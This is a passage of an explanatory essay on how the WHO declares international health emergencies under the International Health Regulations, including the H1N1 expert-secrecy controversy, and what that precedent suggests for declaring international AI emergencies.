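# The WHO Emergency Committee and international health emergency declarations as a model for declaring AI emergencies

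## What an international health emergency declaration is

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC, which people in the field pronounce "fake") is a formal alarm that the World Health Organization (WHO) raises about a health danger that could cross borders. WHO is the United Nations health agency, and only sovereign states can be members. Its authority to raise the alarm comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules on how countries detect, report and respond to such dangers. The members adopted the present version in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2002–2004, and it took effect in 2007. WHO has declared nine such emergencies since then.

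In recent years, several people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) governance have proposed giving an international body a similar power to declare AI emergencies. WHO's power to declare health emergencies is the obvious precedent, and it has been in use for nearly twenty years, with mixed results.

### The test and the people who apply it

The Regulations define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. WHO has explained "extraordinary" as serious, sudden, unusual or unexpected.

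Two of those elements require only a credible risk, so they can be met before the disease has reached a second country or governments have failed to cope alone. The definition sets no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries, so every decision requires judgement, and many of the disputes over declarations have been about that judgement.

In the Regulations, "disease" means illness from any source, including chemical and radiological accidents. This is why Dolea (2023), a WHO official who runs a unit of the IHR secretariat, includes the International Atomic Energy Agency in her diagram of who communicates with whom. But all nine declarations have concerned viruses.

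The process starts with governments. Every State Party (a country that has accepted the International Health Regulations) keeps a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour and that reports unusual events to a contact point in one of WHO's regional offices. One person, WHO's elected Director-General (currently Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus), decides whether an event is an emergency. The Regulations use the word "determining" for what journalists call "declaring" an emergency.

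The Director-General consults an Emergency Committee, a temporary group of experts he picks, mainly from a standing roster, to consider one event. The committee says whether it thinks the event is a PHEIC and what advice WHO should give countries. It can meet more than once before a declaration. For COVID-19, according to WHO's *IHR emergency committees*, the committee first met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the declaration followed a second meeting on 30 January. The committee's view does not bind the Director-General. Tedros declared the 2022 mpox emergency although the committee was divided, and in May 2026 he declared an Ebola emergency before any committee had met, which no Director-General had done before.

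### The declarations so far

Seven of the nine emergencies have ended. The table counts full months up to 1 December 2026.

| Event | Declared | Ended | Full months |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 15 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Continuing at last review, August 2026 | 150 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | 19 |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 9 |
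| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 11 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 39 |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 9 |
| Mpox (a different strain) | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 12 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), DRC and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Continuing at last review, 18 November 2026 | 6 |

The polio emergency is unusual for how many times its committee has met. When WHO declared it, the Director-General asked the committee to review the situation every three months, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*, and the committee has done so ever since. It held its 45th meeting in May 2026. The Zika committee met five times in all, according to WHO's *IHR Emergency Committees*.

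The latest polio renewal that WHO has announced took effect on 21 August 2026. By then Afghanistan and Pakistan had reported four cases of wild poliovirus between them for the year, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026). The committee still agreed unanimously that the emergency continued, because the goal is eradication, 57 environmental samples in Pakistan had tested positive for the virus, and around 250,000 children in one part of the country remained out of vaccinators' reach. But the label does not indicate scale. In the autumn of 2026 it covered both polio, with four wild-virus cases that year, and an Ebola outbreak with more than 11,000 cases. It also fits polio poorly, since after twelve years as a declared emergency polio looks more like a standing condition (a continuing harm with no clear end) than a sudden event.

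WHO can keep giving advice after an emergency ends. *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), by the international lawyers Nannini and Burci, describes how this worked in 2023. Tedros ended the COVID-19 and mpox emergencies in May of that year but left the temporary recommendations, the time-limited advice that goes with an emergency, in place for another three months. In August he replaced them with standing recommendations, which are longer-lasting advice for diseases that countries will have to manage for years. Nannini and Burci call this a landmark step.

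There have also been events that a committee considered and WHO did not declare:

- Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus infection. The committee met ten times between 2013 and 2015 and never advised a declaration.
- Yellow fever in Angola and the DRC, 2016.
- Ebola in Équateur province in the west of the DRC, May 2018.

The committee for the Ebola outbreak that began in the east of the DRC later in 2018 advised against a declaration three times before WHO declared an emergency in July 2019. Other outbreaks never reached a committee. *Public health emergencies of international concern* (Wilder-Smith and Osman, 2020) lists six declarations between 2007 and 2020, along with several other emerging diseases for which WHO made none. The table therefore shows when WHO chose to declare an emergency, and it is a poor guide to which outbreaks of the period were the worst.

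### Declaring is not commanding

When a government declares a state of emergency at home, it usually gains powers such as closing businesses, moving troops and spending money without the normal approvals. WHO gains very little power of this kind when it declares an international health emergency. Its power is declaratory, meaning that it can officially state that an emergency exists but cannot order anyone to act. The declaration's main legal effect is to let the Director-General issue temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed and which no country has to follow. A government that shuts its border against WHO's advice owes WHO an explanation, but WHO cannot reopen the border.

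Press coverage sometimes presents WHO's recommendations as binding restrictions. In August 2026, Daily Pakistan reported that the country faced another three months of "international travel restrictions", but WHO had only renewed a set of recommendations, which affect travellers only if a government implements them.

The Regulations also provide no automatic funding when an emergency is declared. Donors may well give more than they would have otherwise, but each decides separately.

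The current Ebola emergency shows the limits clearly. Tedros declared it on 17 May 2026 and judged that it did not meet the test for a "pandemic emergency", a higher tier that WHO's members added to the Regulations in 2024. The declaration was early by international standards. According to WAM's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda a global public health emergency* (2026), two days before the declaration the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths in Ituri, a remote province of the DRC.

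Six months later, there were 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Of the 720 deaths that health authorities reported in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 happened outside treatment centres, so many patients were getting care late or not at all. WHO named rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. When Tedros announced on 18 November that the emergency would continue, he called on governments and partners to "raise the resources needed" and asked governments and armed groups to protect health workers, according to Axadle's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response*. On 27 November, WHO (2026) issued updated recommendations under a headline that called for better security. The Director-General can ask for security, but he has no troops of his own and no authority over anyone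 else's.

Uganda came under the same declaration on the same day as the DRC. It had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, and on 27 August, after 42 days without a new case, WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention declared it free of Ebola, as allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reported. Fifteen of Uganda's cases were imported, and health workers could trace more than 800 contacts, while in the DRC attackers were targeting medical vehicles. The countries differed in conditions on the ground and in what each government could do, and the declaration changed neither. The declaration may still have been useful, since nobody knows how the outbreak would have gone without it. Almost every attempt to judge such declarations faces the same difficulty.

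### Incident, emergency, crisis

A similar system for AI would run into a problem with definitions before it ran into one with institutions. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit that works on international AI governance, reported from the 2025 Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law that definitions of "AI incident" are "inconsistent and unclear". Its website also has an explainer, *What Is an Artificial Intelligence Crisis and What Does It Mean to Prepare for One?*, on how an international framework could stop hazards from escalating. The idea of escalation is useful here and suggests three levels.

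An AI incident is a harmful event, or a near miss, that involves an AI system. An AI emergency is an incident that needs urgent action. An AI crisis is an emergency that ordinary means of response can't handle.

In a hypothetical case, hospitals in a dozen countries use the same AI system to suggest drug doses, and an update introduces a fault. If a pharmacist in one hospital notices a wrong dose and stops it, that is an incident, even though no patient was harmed. If the same fault then turns up in forty hospitals and somebody has to switch the system off that day, it is an emergency. It becomes a crisis if the hospitals and their regulators can no longer cope by their usual methods, because the hospitals have no other way of checking doses and the supplier cannot say which patients have already received a wrong one.

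The levels are based on what the response requires, and the number of people harmed matters only insofar as it affects the response. Unlike the PHEIC definition, the levels don't take geography into account. An AI emergency could stay within one country and be that country's concern alone. Identifying an international emergency therefore takes a further test, such as what people in this field call escalation criteria, which are rules for deciding when an incident should pass from national handling to international coordination.

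No such rules are in operation for AI, and no worldwide rule requires a government to tell any other about an AI incident. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) note that requirements to report AI incidents are starting to appear in regulation, but that nothing settles when a reported incident should be escalated. They propose a framework that governments could use as a common reference point while each responds under its own law. Health has had a rough equivalent since 2007, in the three-part definition and the duty on governments to report events that might meet it.

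A government facing an AI emergency also has no international body to report it to. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that, unlike in disaster relief, no international body is responsible for coordinating responses to AI incidents, countries share no standard protocol for reporting them, and no technical team stands ready to diagnose and contain the harm. The Future Society's roundtable found that the capacity to respond "exists on paper only". These sources are not independent, since one of the six people who wrote the escalation paper works at The Future Society, and the forum post praises the organisation's work. All of them call for new institutions, so they might be expected to overstate the gap. But they are plainly right that no international body has this role, because no treaty gives any body the authority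 to declare an AI emergency for the world. A national government can declare one under its own law, but other governments can ignore it.

Jon Truby asked in TIME, "Who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency?" (quoted in Lagadec 2026). Nobody currently does. What it would take to change that is a separate question from whether WHO's method is worth copying. Governments might create a body with the power to declare an AI emergency but give it a poor way of using that power. Or they might admire WHO's arrangement of one official, one committee and one published test but still refuse to let anyone hold such a power over AI.

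## 2003–2007: how WHO got the power to declare

In the spring of 2003, airline passengers were spreading severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, between countries. WHO's secretariat, the permanent staff under the Director-General, issued global alerts and advised people to stay away from Toronto, Hong Kong and several provinces of China. It had no clear legal authority to do this. According to a post on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog, the health regulations of the time, which dated from 1951 and 1969, gave WHO "basically no authority" beyond gathering and passing on information.

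WHO had not behaved like this before. Heath (2016) recalls in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* that the secretariat used to keep quiet even about outbreaks that the press was already covering widely. By the end of the 1990s, many people had dismissed the organisation as a relic. Heath, a US State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, thinks the 2003 warnings probably did serious economic and political damage to the places they named, but WHO won wide praise for acting fast.

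It is harder to say whether WHO had acted lawfully. An international organisation may use only the powers its members have given it, as the International Court of Justice told WHO in 1996 in reply to a question about nuclear weapons. But the court had held in 1949 that an organisation also has the powers its duties necessarily imply. A defender of the SARS warnings could argue that a health agency cannot do its job if it may not warn people about a deadly disease. A critic could answer that telling the world to avoid a particular city goes well beyond passing on information.

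The members then wrote new rules to settle the matter for the future. Work on these had begun before SARS, and some scholars later described the SARS response as an early trial of powers the drafters already had in mind. The outbreak made the case for the new rules much easier to win. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all WHO's members, adopted the new Regulations on 23 May 2005.

WHO's members gave it legal authority for what it had done in 2003, but they also limited that authority. In 2003 WHO had spoken directly to travellers. Under the 2005 text it addresses its recommendations to governments, which Heath reads as a "modest attempt to roll back" the power WHO had claimed. He doubts that this changes much, since WHO must also publish the recommendations and travellers can read them. The procedural rules, which did not exist in 2003, probably matter more. The 2005 Regulations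 require the Director-General to consult the affected country and a committee of experts, and they set a date on which the advice lapses.

### Why the Regulations bind countries that did not sign them

Most treaties bind only the states that choose to join them, but WHO's Constitution, its founding treaty, lets the Assembly adopt regulations on a short list of subjects that bind members by default. Article 21 covers "sanitary and quarantine requirements" and other procedures against the international spread of disease (Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues, 2020, *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*). Under Article 22, the regulations take effect for every member, including those that do nothing, except any that notify the Director-General in time that they reject them or accept them only with reservations.

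The 2005 Regulations entered into force on 15 June 2007, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*. Nannini and Burci list 196 parties as of early 2024: all 194 WHO members, the Holy See and Liechtenstein.

The opt-out also applies to amendments. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) began the period for objecting to the 2024 changes on 19 September of that year. Most governments had ten months from that date to object, and the amendments took effect after twelve months for those that had not. A late rejection would "have no effect". Four countries had rejected the 2022 amendments that shortened these periods, so they kept the older timetable of 18 and 24 months. One drawback of the opt-out is that countries can end up under different versions of the same rules.

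Governments accept this partly because they agreed to it when they joined WHO, and partly because the duties it imposes are fairly light. They must build the capacity to detect outbreaks and must report them, but WHO's advice during an emergency is not binding. A body that wanted to bind states on AI in the same way would first need a founding treaty with a clause like Article 21, and states would have to join it in the ordinary way.

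### From first report to declaration

The original text of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) requires each country to assess health events on its territory with a "decision instrument", a standard set of criteria in an annex. If an event "may constitute" an international emergency, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making that assessment. It must then keep sending details such as laboratory results and numbers of cases and deaths.

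Governments often have reason to stay silent about an outbreak, because the news can drive away tourists and trade. The drafters therefore let WHO act on reports from other sources, such as journalists, doctors or other governments. Countries must also tell WHO, as far as practicable, when they find an imported case that points to a risk elsewhere. Before acting on an unofficial report, WHO must ask the government concerned about it, and the government has 24 hours to send a first reply. WHO must also offer to help assess the danger. If the government refuses, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough to justify it.

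WHO generally may not share a government's own notification with other countries until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread or evidence that the country cannot contain the outbreak. Declaring an emergency is another of these conditions, so it also frees WHO to share information it had been holding in confidence.

If the Director-General thinks an emergency is under way, he must consult the country where the event is occurring about this "preliminary determination". Article 12, reproduced in Dolea's *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, then offers two routes. If the government agrees, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee what temporary recommendations to issue. If the two sides have not agreed within 48 hours, the matter goes through the full committee procedure, after which the Director-General "shall make the final determination".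 The country can therefore argue against a declaration but cannot veto it.

On the first route, it is unclear whether the Director-General must consult the committee before declaring an emergency. Read alone, the paragraph allows a Director-General who has the government's agreement to declare first and then ask the committee what to recommend. But the same article lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider when deciding whether an emergency exists, and Heath reads this to mean that the advice must come first. Every Director-General consulted the committee first until the Ebola declaration of May 2026. The 2024 amendments added the pandemic emergency to Article 12.

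### The committee and the five factors

The Director-General decides who joins the standing roster of experts, but must appoint one person at each country's request. When he picks committee members from the roster, he must consider their expertise and "equitable geographical representation". At least one member should be a nominee of the affected country. He may also add technical advisers. The polio committee had 11 members and one adviser in Dolea's account, and the COVID-19 committee had 18 members and 12 advisers. Committees used to meet by teleconference and now meet by video. WHO checks members for conflicts of interest before each meeting.

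The Director-General must invite the affected country to present its views and tell it the date and agenda as early as possible. The country "may not seek a postponement" in order to prepare. The drafters evidently foresaw that a government might ask for more time to delay the decision. Afghanistan and Pakistan have used their right to be heard at every polio meeting that Dolea covers.

The committee then elects a chair, deliberates and sends the Director-General a short report. Under Article 12 he must consider five things:

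- the information that the affected country has provided;
- the decision instrument, the same one that governments use;
- the committee's advice;
- scientific principles, the available evidence and other relevant information;
- an assessment of the risks to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic.

No item on the list outweighs the others, and none of them binds him. The text does not specify whether a high risk of interference with traffic, the last item, is a reason to declare or a reason not to. It could favor declaring because it shows that the event is already an international problem, or count against declaring because a declaration might prompt governments to close their borders.

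The Director-General must send his decision and the committee's views to all countries and then make them public, so everyone will know if he overrules his advisers. Heath thought that this gave both sides a strong incentive to agree beforehand, and noted that up to 2016 they had always agreed publicly. This remained true until the mpox declaration of 2022.

### Recommendations and how an emergency ends

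On Heath's reading, a Director-General who declares an emergency must issue at least one temporary recommendation, which can cover measures such as vaccination, quarantine, customs checks and refusing entry to travellers. Article 17 requires him to consider the views of the countries concerned, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and whether a measure that restricts travel and trade less would be enough. Article 43 requires countries that take stricter measures to explain them to WHO.

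Article 15 sets the three-month limit on these recommendations. The Director-General can renew or change them after consulting the committee, but they may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. The Assembly agreed to let them run past this limit for both polio and COVID-19. In practice, WHO therefore needs the support of governments to keep issuing this kind of advice in an emergency that lasts more than about two years. The Regulations set no maximum length for the emergency itself.

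Standing recommendations, which last longer, come under Article 16 and do not require an emergency. Nannini and Burci point out that WHO could issue them for a disease that never became an emergency, although so far it has used them only to follow emergencies that had ended. The Director-General must first consult a Review Committee, another body of outside experts, and must submit the recommendations to the Assembly "for its consideration". Nannini and Burci suggest that the drafters wanted political oversight of advice that might affect trade for years. WHO's members therefore have a formal say over routine long-term advice but not over the decision to declare an emergency.

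The Director-General decides when an emergency ends, after hearing the committee. The affected country may propose ending it and make its case to the committee. The definition of an emergency was written for declaring one and contains no test for ending it. Dolea lists this among the known difficulties, and the committees for COVID-19 and the first mpox emergency had to work out their own criteria, such as the number of deaths and the extent of spread.

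### Emergency power in the hands of an official

In Heath's view, the 2005 Regulations belong to a newer type of emergency arrangement, in which international officials and their expert advisers hold the power. Lundgren and colleagues similarly describe the Director-General's power to declare as exclusive. Lawyers usually think of emergency powers as something that national governments have and that international law tries to restrain.

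Heath argues that WHO has emergency power even though it cannot order anyone to do anything, because he defines authority as the capacity to get others to defer to you. If WHO advises against travel to a city, people cancel their trips whether or not their government has acted. A declaration can also increase demand for a vaccine and put pressure on governments to supply it. But SARS is among his best examples, and WHO had no legal basis for this influence in 2003. The 2005 text therefore seems to have set rules for using WHO's power rather than created it. That power came from the trust that travellers and governments placed in WHO, which a treaty cannot create by itself.

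Heath's main criticism is that this kind of power fits badly with a body whose authority rests on expertise. Experts can estimate how fast a virus spreads, but whether the situation justifies extraordinary action is, he writes, "a fundamentally nonscientific question", because it involves weighing deaths against livelihoods and one country's losses against another's safety. Nearly half of WHO's professional staff are medical specialists, and the committees consist mostly of scientists, doctors and health-policy experts. Their decisions therefore risk satisfying nobody, because they are too political to defend as science and the people who make them have no political mandate.

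Heath also describes the limits on this power. WHO is short of money, and the rules require the Director-General to consult and to publish. The committee could be a check, but the Director-General chooses its members. Because governments have so little formal control over a declaration, Heath expects some of them to seek influence less visibly, through personal ties or the funding on which WHO depends. Private donors could do the same. By 2012–2013 the Gates Foundation had become WHO's largest single contributor.

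Some legal scholars doubt that rules can restrain emergency power at all. They argue that nobody can foresee every crisis, so lawmakers write vague standards, and officials under pressure stretch them. Heath accepts much of this but replies that it applies more to standards than to procedure. The Regulations partly support him. Their definition of an emergency is loose enough to cover almost any serious outbreak, while their deadlines of 24 hours, 48 hours and three months leave little to interpret. But a precise procedure can still produce a poor decision, and it gives the Director-General little help in deciding whether an outbreak is extraordinary.

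Heath proposes that WHO convene committees much earlier and declare an emergency only when national governments can no longer cope, even with help from international networks of experts. He would also bring in people with knowledge of other fields, such as human rights and economics, let the public comment on appointments, and force disagreement among the advisers into the open.

The first proposal seems the weakest. The present definition requires only that an event may need a coordinated response, so waiting until national systems were overwhelmed would probably delay declarations. Early committee meetings would make up for some of that delay. Wider membership has a drawback too, as Heath admits, because more kinds of expert may produce advice that is harder to follow.

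WHO has moved some way towards the third. A review after COVID-19 recommended that committee members should not have to reach a consensus. According to Dolea, the committee's report to the Director-General now includes dissenting views but does not name the members who held them.

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, two specialists writing in the journal *Science* suggested an arrangement like WHO's for nuclear disasters. By then WHO had used its new power to declare emergencies once, for swine flu.

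## 2009–2011: swine flu and the unnamed experts

In April 2009 more than 400 people in La Gloria, a pig-farming community in eastern Mexico, had a flu-like illness. Local newspapers blamed pollution from the farms. The Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office, saw the reports and asked the Mexican government about them. On 12 April the government confirmed the outbreak and said it might be an international emergency.

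WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011) contains an outside expert committee's account of what happened next. In mid-April a US laboratory found that two children in California had caught an influenza virus never before seen in people. On 23 April laboratories in the United States and Canada confirmed that patients in Mexico had the same virus. WHO staff began picking an Emergency Committee from the roster the next day, when Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, most of them unconfirmed, and 59 deaths. The Emergency Committee met by telephone on the afternoon of 25 April and agreed that an emergency was under way. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared it that day.

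The committee also had to advise on a second alert system, the numbered phases in WHO's influenza guidance, which the Regulations did not mention. The phases showed governments how far a new virus had spread, and phase 6 meant a pandemic. On 25 April the committee advised staying at phase 3, and two days later it advised moving to phase 4. On 29 April Chan decided on phase 5 after talking to only three members: the chair, the vice-chair and the rapporteur. On 11 June, with more than 26,000 confirmed cases in over 70 countries, the committee unanimously advised moving to phase 6, and Chan announced a pandemic.

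Phase 6 measured only how widely the virus had spread. Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, had told reporters that declaring it would not mean people were getting sicker, and Chan said she expected a pandemic of moderate severity. But some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic, so the announcement was worth a lot of money to manufacturers. Most of the later controversy was about the pandemic declaration rather than the emergency declared in April.

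### Why WHO kept the names secret

The committee met nine times before Chan ended the emergency on 10 August 2010, according to WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*. During those 15 months WHO named only its chair, John Mackenzie, an Australian professor of tropical infectious diseases. WHO's *Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 briefing note 19* (2009) says that members signed a confidentiality agreement, declared their interests and worked without pay. A WHO spokesman, Gregory Hartl, said the secrecy was meant "to protect the committee from outside influences", especially drug companies.

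WHO already withheld the names of many expert groups until they had finished their work. Those groups often met for a single day, but this committee sat for more than a year, so the public could not find out who was advising WHO on the pandemic while it lasted.

### The BMJ investigation

In June 2010 the BMJ, a British medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, published a joint investigation into WHO's influenza advisers. The investigation, *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), dealt mostly with advice given before the Emergency Committee existed. WHO's 2004 guidelines had told governments that they would need to stockpile antiviral drugs in advance if they wanted them for a pandemic. Fred Hayden, who wrote the annex with this advice, confirmed that Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him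 for lectures and consultancy at the time. Arnold Monto and Karl Nicholson, who wrote two other annexes, had also received money from drug companies.

WHO published the guidelines without mentioning any of these payments. Under its own rules from the year before, people with a conflict of interest were supposed to stay out of the work that the conflict affected. When the journalists asked for the experts' declarations of interest, Chan's office refused to release them.

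Monto and Nicholson had themselves listed their payments in medical journals, and a BMJ editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, accepted that most of the advisers were open about such ties in other settings. WHO's silence is harder to understand because a determined reader could partly piece together the withheld information from the journals.

Cohen and Carter could confirm three members of the Emergency Committee. Masato Tashiro, a Japanese government scientist, said his post barred him from having private interests. John Wood worked for a British public institute that is legally required to test vaccines and so deals closely with their makers. Monto had received $3,000 in speaker's fees in 2009 from GlaxoSmithKline, which sold a rival antiviral. Cohen and Carter asked whether industry supporters on the committee had pressed for a pandemic declaration, but did not show that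 any had. They also had no direct evidence that the earlier payments had shaped the 2004 advice, as Medical Xpress (2010) noted. They did show that WHO could not, or would not, explain how it had handled interests it had asked its experts to declare. *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010) quotes Chan's reply in a letter to the journal: "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making."

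WHO released the full list in August 2010. It had fifteen members and one adviser, six of whom had declared interests, according to *WHO releases names of experts and advisor to the Emergency Committee* by KEI, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines. Five of the six reported past or current support from drug companies, according to Health24's *H1N1 advisors linked to industry*. WHO said that none of the interests justified excluding anyone from all or part of the work, and that the other members had known about them.

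At least ten of the fifteen members had therefore declared no interests. The advice of 11 June was unanimous, so the committee would probably have given the same advice without the members who had declared interests, unless those members had persuaded their colleagues.

Cohen and Carter also reported that in early May 2009 WHO had removed a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its definition of a pandemic. The review committee, which could read WHO's internal documents, concluded that the official definition had always depended on spread alone, and that staff had edited some web pages to match it. Its account is probably right. But WHO made the edit without notice or explanation, a few weeks before it announced a pandemic that turned out to be mild for most people, so anyone who had read the old page had good reason to be suspicious.

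### The Council of Europe's inquiry

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) brings together members of national parliaments and has no authority over WHO. It asked Paul Flynn, a British Labour MP, to look into the pandemic. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010) criticised WHO, the European Union and national health authorities.

On 24 June the assembly adopted a resolution based on Flynn's report by 60 of the 62 votes cast, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010). In PACE's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), members complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear, and regretted that WHO would not publish the experts' names. They wanted health authorities to publish every adviser's interests, keep people with conflicts of interest out of sensitive decisions, and hear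 experts who disagreed. They also asked governments to give WHO stable funding and to consider a public fund for independent research, which the drug industry might be required to pay for.

The assembly said that a lack of transparency had "generated concerns" about industry influence, but it did not claim that such influence had occurred. In a statement carried by PACE (2010), Flynn welcomed the publication of the names that August. He thought the experts had got it wrong but acknowledged that their task was hard, and he asked that in future the public be told from the outset who was giving the advice.

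### What the review committee concluded

Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired WHO's own review, which had begun before either of these inquiries reported. Cohen and Carter doubted its independence because 13 of its 29 members, including Mackenzie, were on the roster from which WHO picks Emergency Committees. Mackenzie later resigned from the review and gave evidence to it instead. The reviewers opened their hearings to the press and took evidence from critics, including Flynn and the BMJ's editor.

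The reviewers reported in 2011 that they had found "no evidence of malfeasance". They had interviewed WHO staff, advisers and company representatives and read internal documents, and had found no attempt by a company to influence a decision. They also pointed out that Chan had waited to declare phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, which counts against the theory that she was rushing to trigger the vaccine contracts. A search of this kind is much less likely to detect a scientist's tendency to think well of a drug he has worked on for years than a payment or an incriminating email. The reviewers' own explanation, that people in public health prefer to err on the side of safety, doesn't rule out that tendency.

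The reviewers answered the charge of exaggeration by arguing that critics should judge WHO by what people knew in mid-2009, when governments had to order vaccine. The early evidence was alarming. In a study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. That August, a panel of advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States, though the actual number was far lower. Some vaccine also went unused because planners had expected everyone to need two doses, and trials then showed that one was usually enough.

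This is a good answer to the complaint that WHO overreacted in June 2009, but a weaker one to the assembly's other complaint, that WHO was slow to correct itself afterwards. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies how people understand risk, told Cohen and Carter that WHO kept to its estimate of two billion cases even after the winter in Australia and New Zealand had produced nothing on that scale. The reviewers criticised WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity and for ending its regular press conferences once it had declared the pandemic.

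They were also blunt about the committee. They accepted that WHO had kept the names secret to protect members from pressure, but found that the secrecy "paradoxically fed suspicions that the Organization had something to hide". They criticised Chan's consultation of three members over phase 5, and they thought WHO had dealt with members' interests too late. Their recommendations were:

- WHO should publish each member's name, background and relevant relationships when it proposes to appoint them.
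- Members should serve a probationary period during which the public can comment.
- WHO should set clear standards for when a conflict disqualifies someone, and appoint an ethics officer.
- All members should be invited to every major discussion.

They said the discussions should stay confidential so that the Director-General hears candid advice, but that this confidentiality made it more important to be open about who took part. WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response* records that the World Health Assembly urged governments to support all fifteen of the review's recommendations.

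### Did secrecy protect anyone?

Vaccine makers whose contracts depended on one announcement had an obvious motive to lobby the people advising on it, so keeping the members' names secret seemed reasonable. But secrecy could protect the members only if the companies couldn't work out who they were. Cohen and Carter found about 15 influenza specialists on the roster of some 160 experts and confirmed three members, one of them from a biography that a medical society had published. Companies that already paid some of these scientists would have found the members easier to identify, so the secrecy probably hid the names from the public more effectively than from the industry.

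The secrecy also caused trouble for people outside the committee. David Salisbury chaired WHO's standing advisory group on vaccines, whose membership was public. He told Cohen and Carter that journalists had assumed his group was behind the pandemic decisions and had subjected its members to "unfair personal abuse". Defenders of secrecy could also cite this as evidence that publicly named experts risk abuse. Salisbury would keep names confidential when publishing them might put someone in danger, for example in discussions of bioterrorism, but saw no such danger with influenza.

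Nobody can say how much of the distrust came from the secrecy, since a mild pandemic that left governments with surplus vaccine would have angered people anyway. But WHO could have published the members' names in April 2009 with little downside, and anyone could then have looked up their industry ties in the medical journals.

But publishing the names does not remove the conflicts of interest. People's Health Movement's *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* quotes a WHO defender who compared the advisers to footballers, since every club wants the best player and there are few good ones. Good influenza experts are scarce, and anyone choosing experts on AI would face the same shortage. Barbara Mintzes, a Canadian researcher on drug promotion, suggested that committees could consult experts with industry ties without giving them a seat. Fineberg took a similar view before his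 review reported, telling the BMJ that "revealing is not enough" when experts influence policy.

### How WHO chooses and names members now

WHO changed its policy in 2011 and now publishes the names of committee members, with advisers listed separately. Staff still check members' interests before each meeting, and WHO can exclude an expert from all or part of the work because of an interest.

WHO seems not to have adopted the public comment period, since Heath was still proposing something similar in 2016. The 2024 amendments require the Director-General to send the committee's composition to all governments and make it public, so a later Director-General could not return to the 2009 practice of withholding members' names without breaking the Regulations.

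Publishing the members' names has also drawn attention to their ties to governments. In *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*, the political scientist Pielke went through the published list for the COVID-19 committee in 2020 and found that national governments employed at least half of its 19 members. Outsiders could not have made this count in 2009, when the names were secret. WHO's rules forbid members to take instructions from any government, but Pielke doubted that this was realistic.

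WHO discloses much less about what happens in the meetings. It issues a statement after each one but no minutes showing who argued for what. In 2020 Pielke could not establish whether committees took formal votes. WHO has since become more open about disagreement, as when the mpox committee split in 2022, but it still does not name the dissenters. The amended text requires only the committee's "views", so a summary is enough.

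*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency*, by Mullen, Potter and colleagues, compared 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks with the three parts of the definition of an emergency. It found that the committees often did not explain which parts an event had met, and that they interpreted the same parts inconsistently. One committee, advising on Ebola in 2019, considered whether a declaration would bring any "added benefit", which the definition does not mention. In a law journal article, Villarreal (2022) concluded that WHO should be more accountable for how it uses its emergency powers.

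The argument for keeping individual opinions confidential is better than the one for hiding the names was. A government scientist may find it hard to call an outbreak in her own country, or in an ally's, an emergency if her minister will read how she voted. Confidentiality gives her some protection, though it also hides any pressure her minister has already applied. A committee can still explain, without naming anyone, which parts of the definition it thought an event had met and what evidence persuaded it.

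## 2013–2019: deciding on uncertain evidence (MERS, Zika and Ebola)

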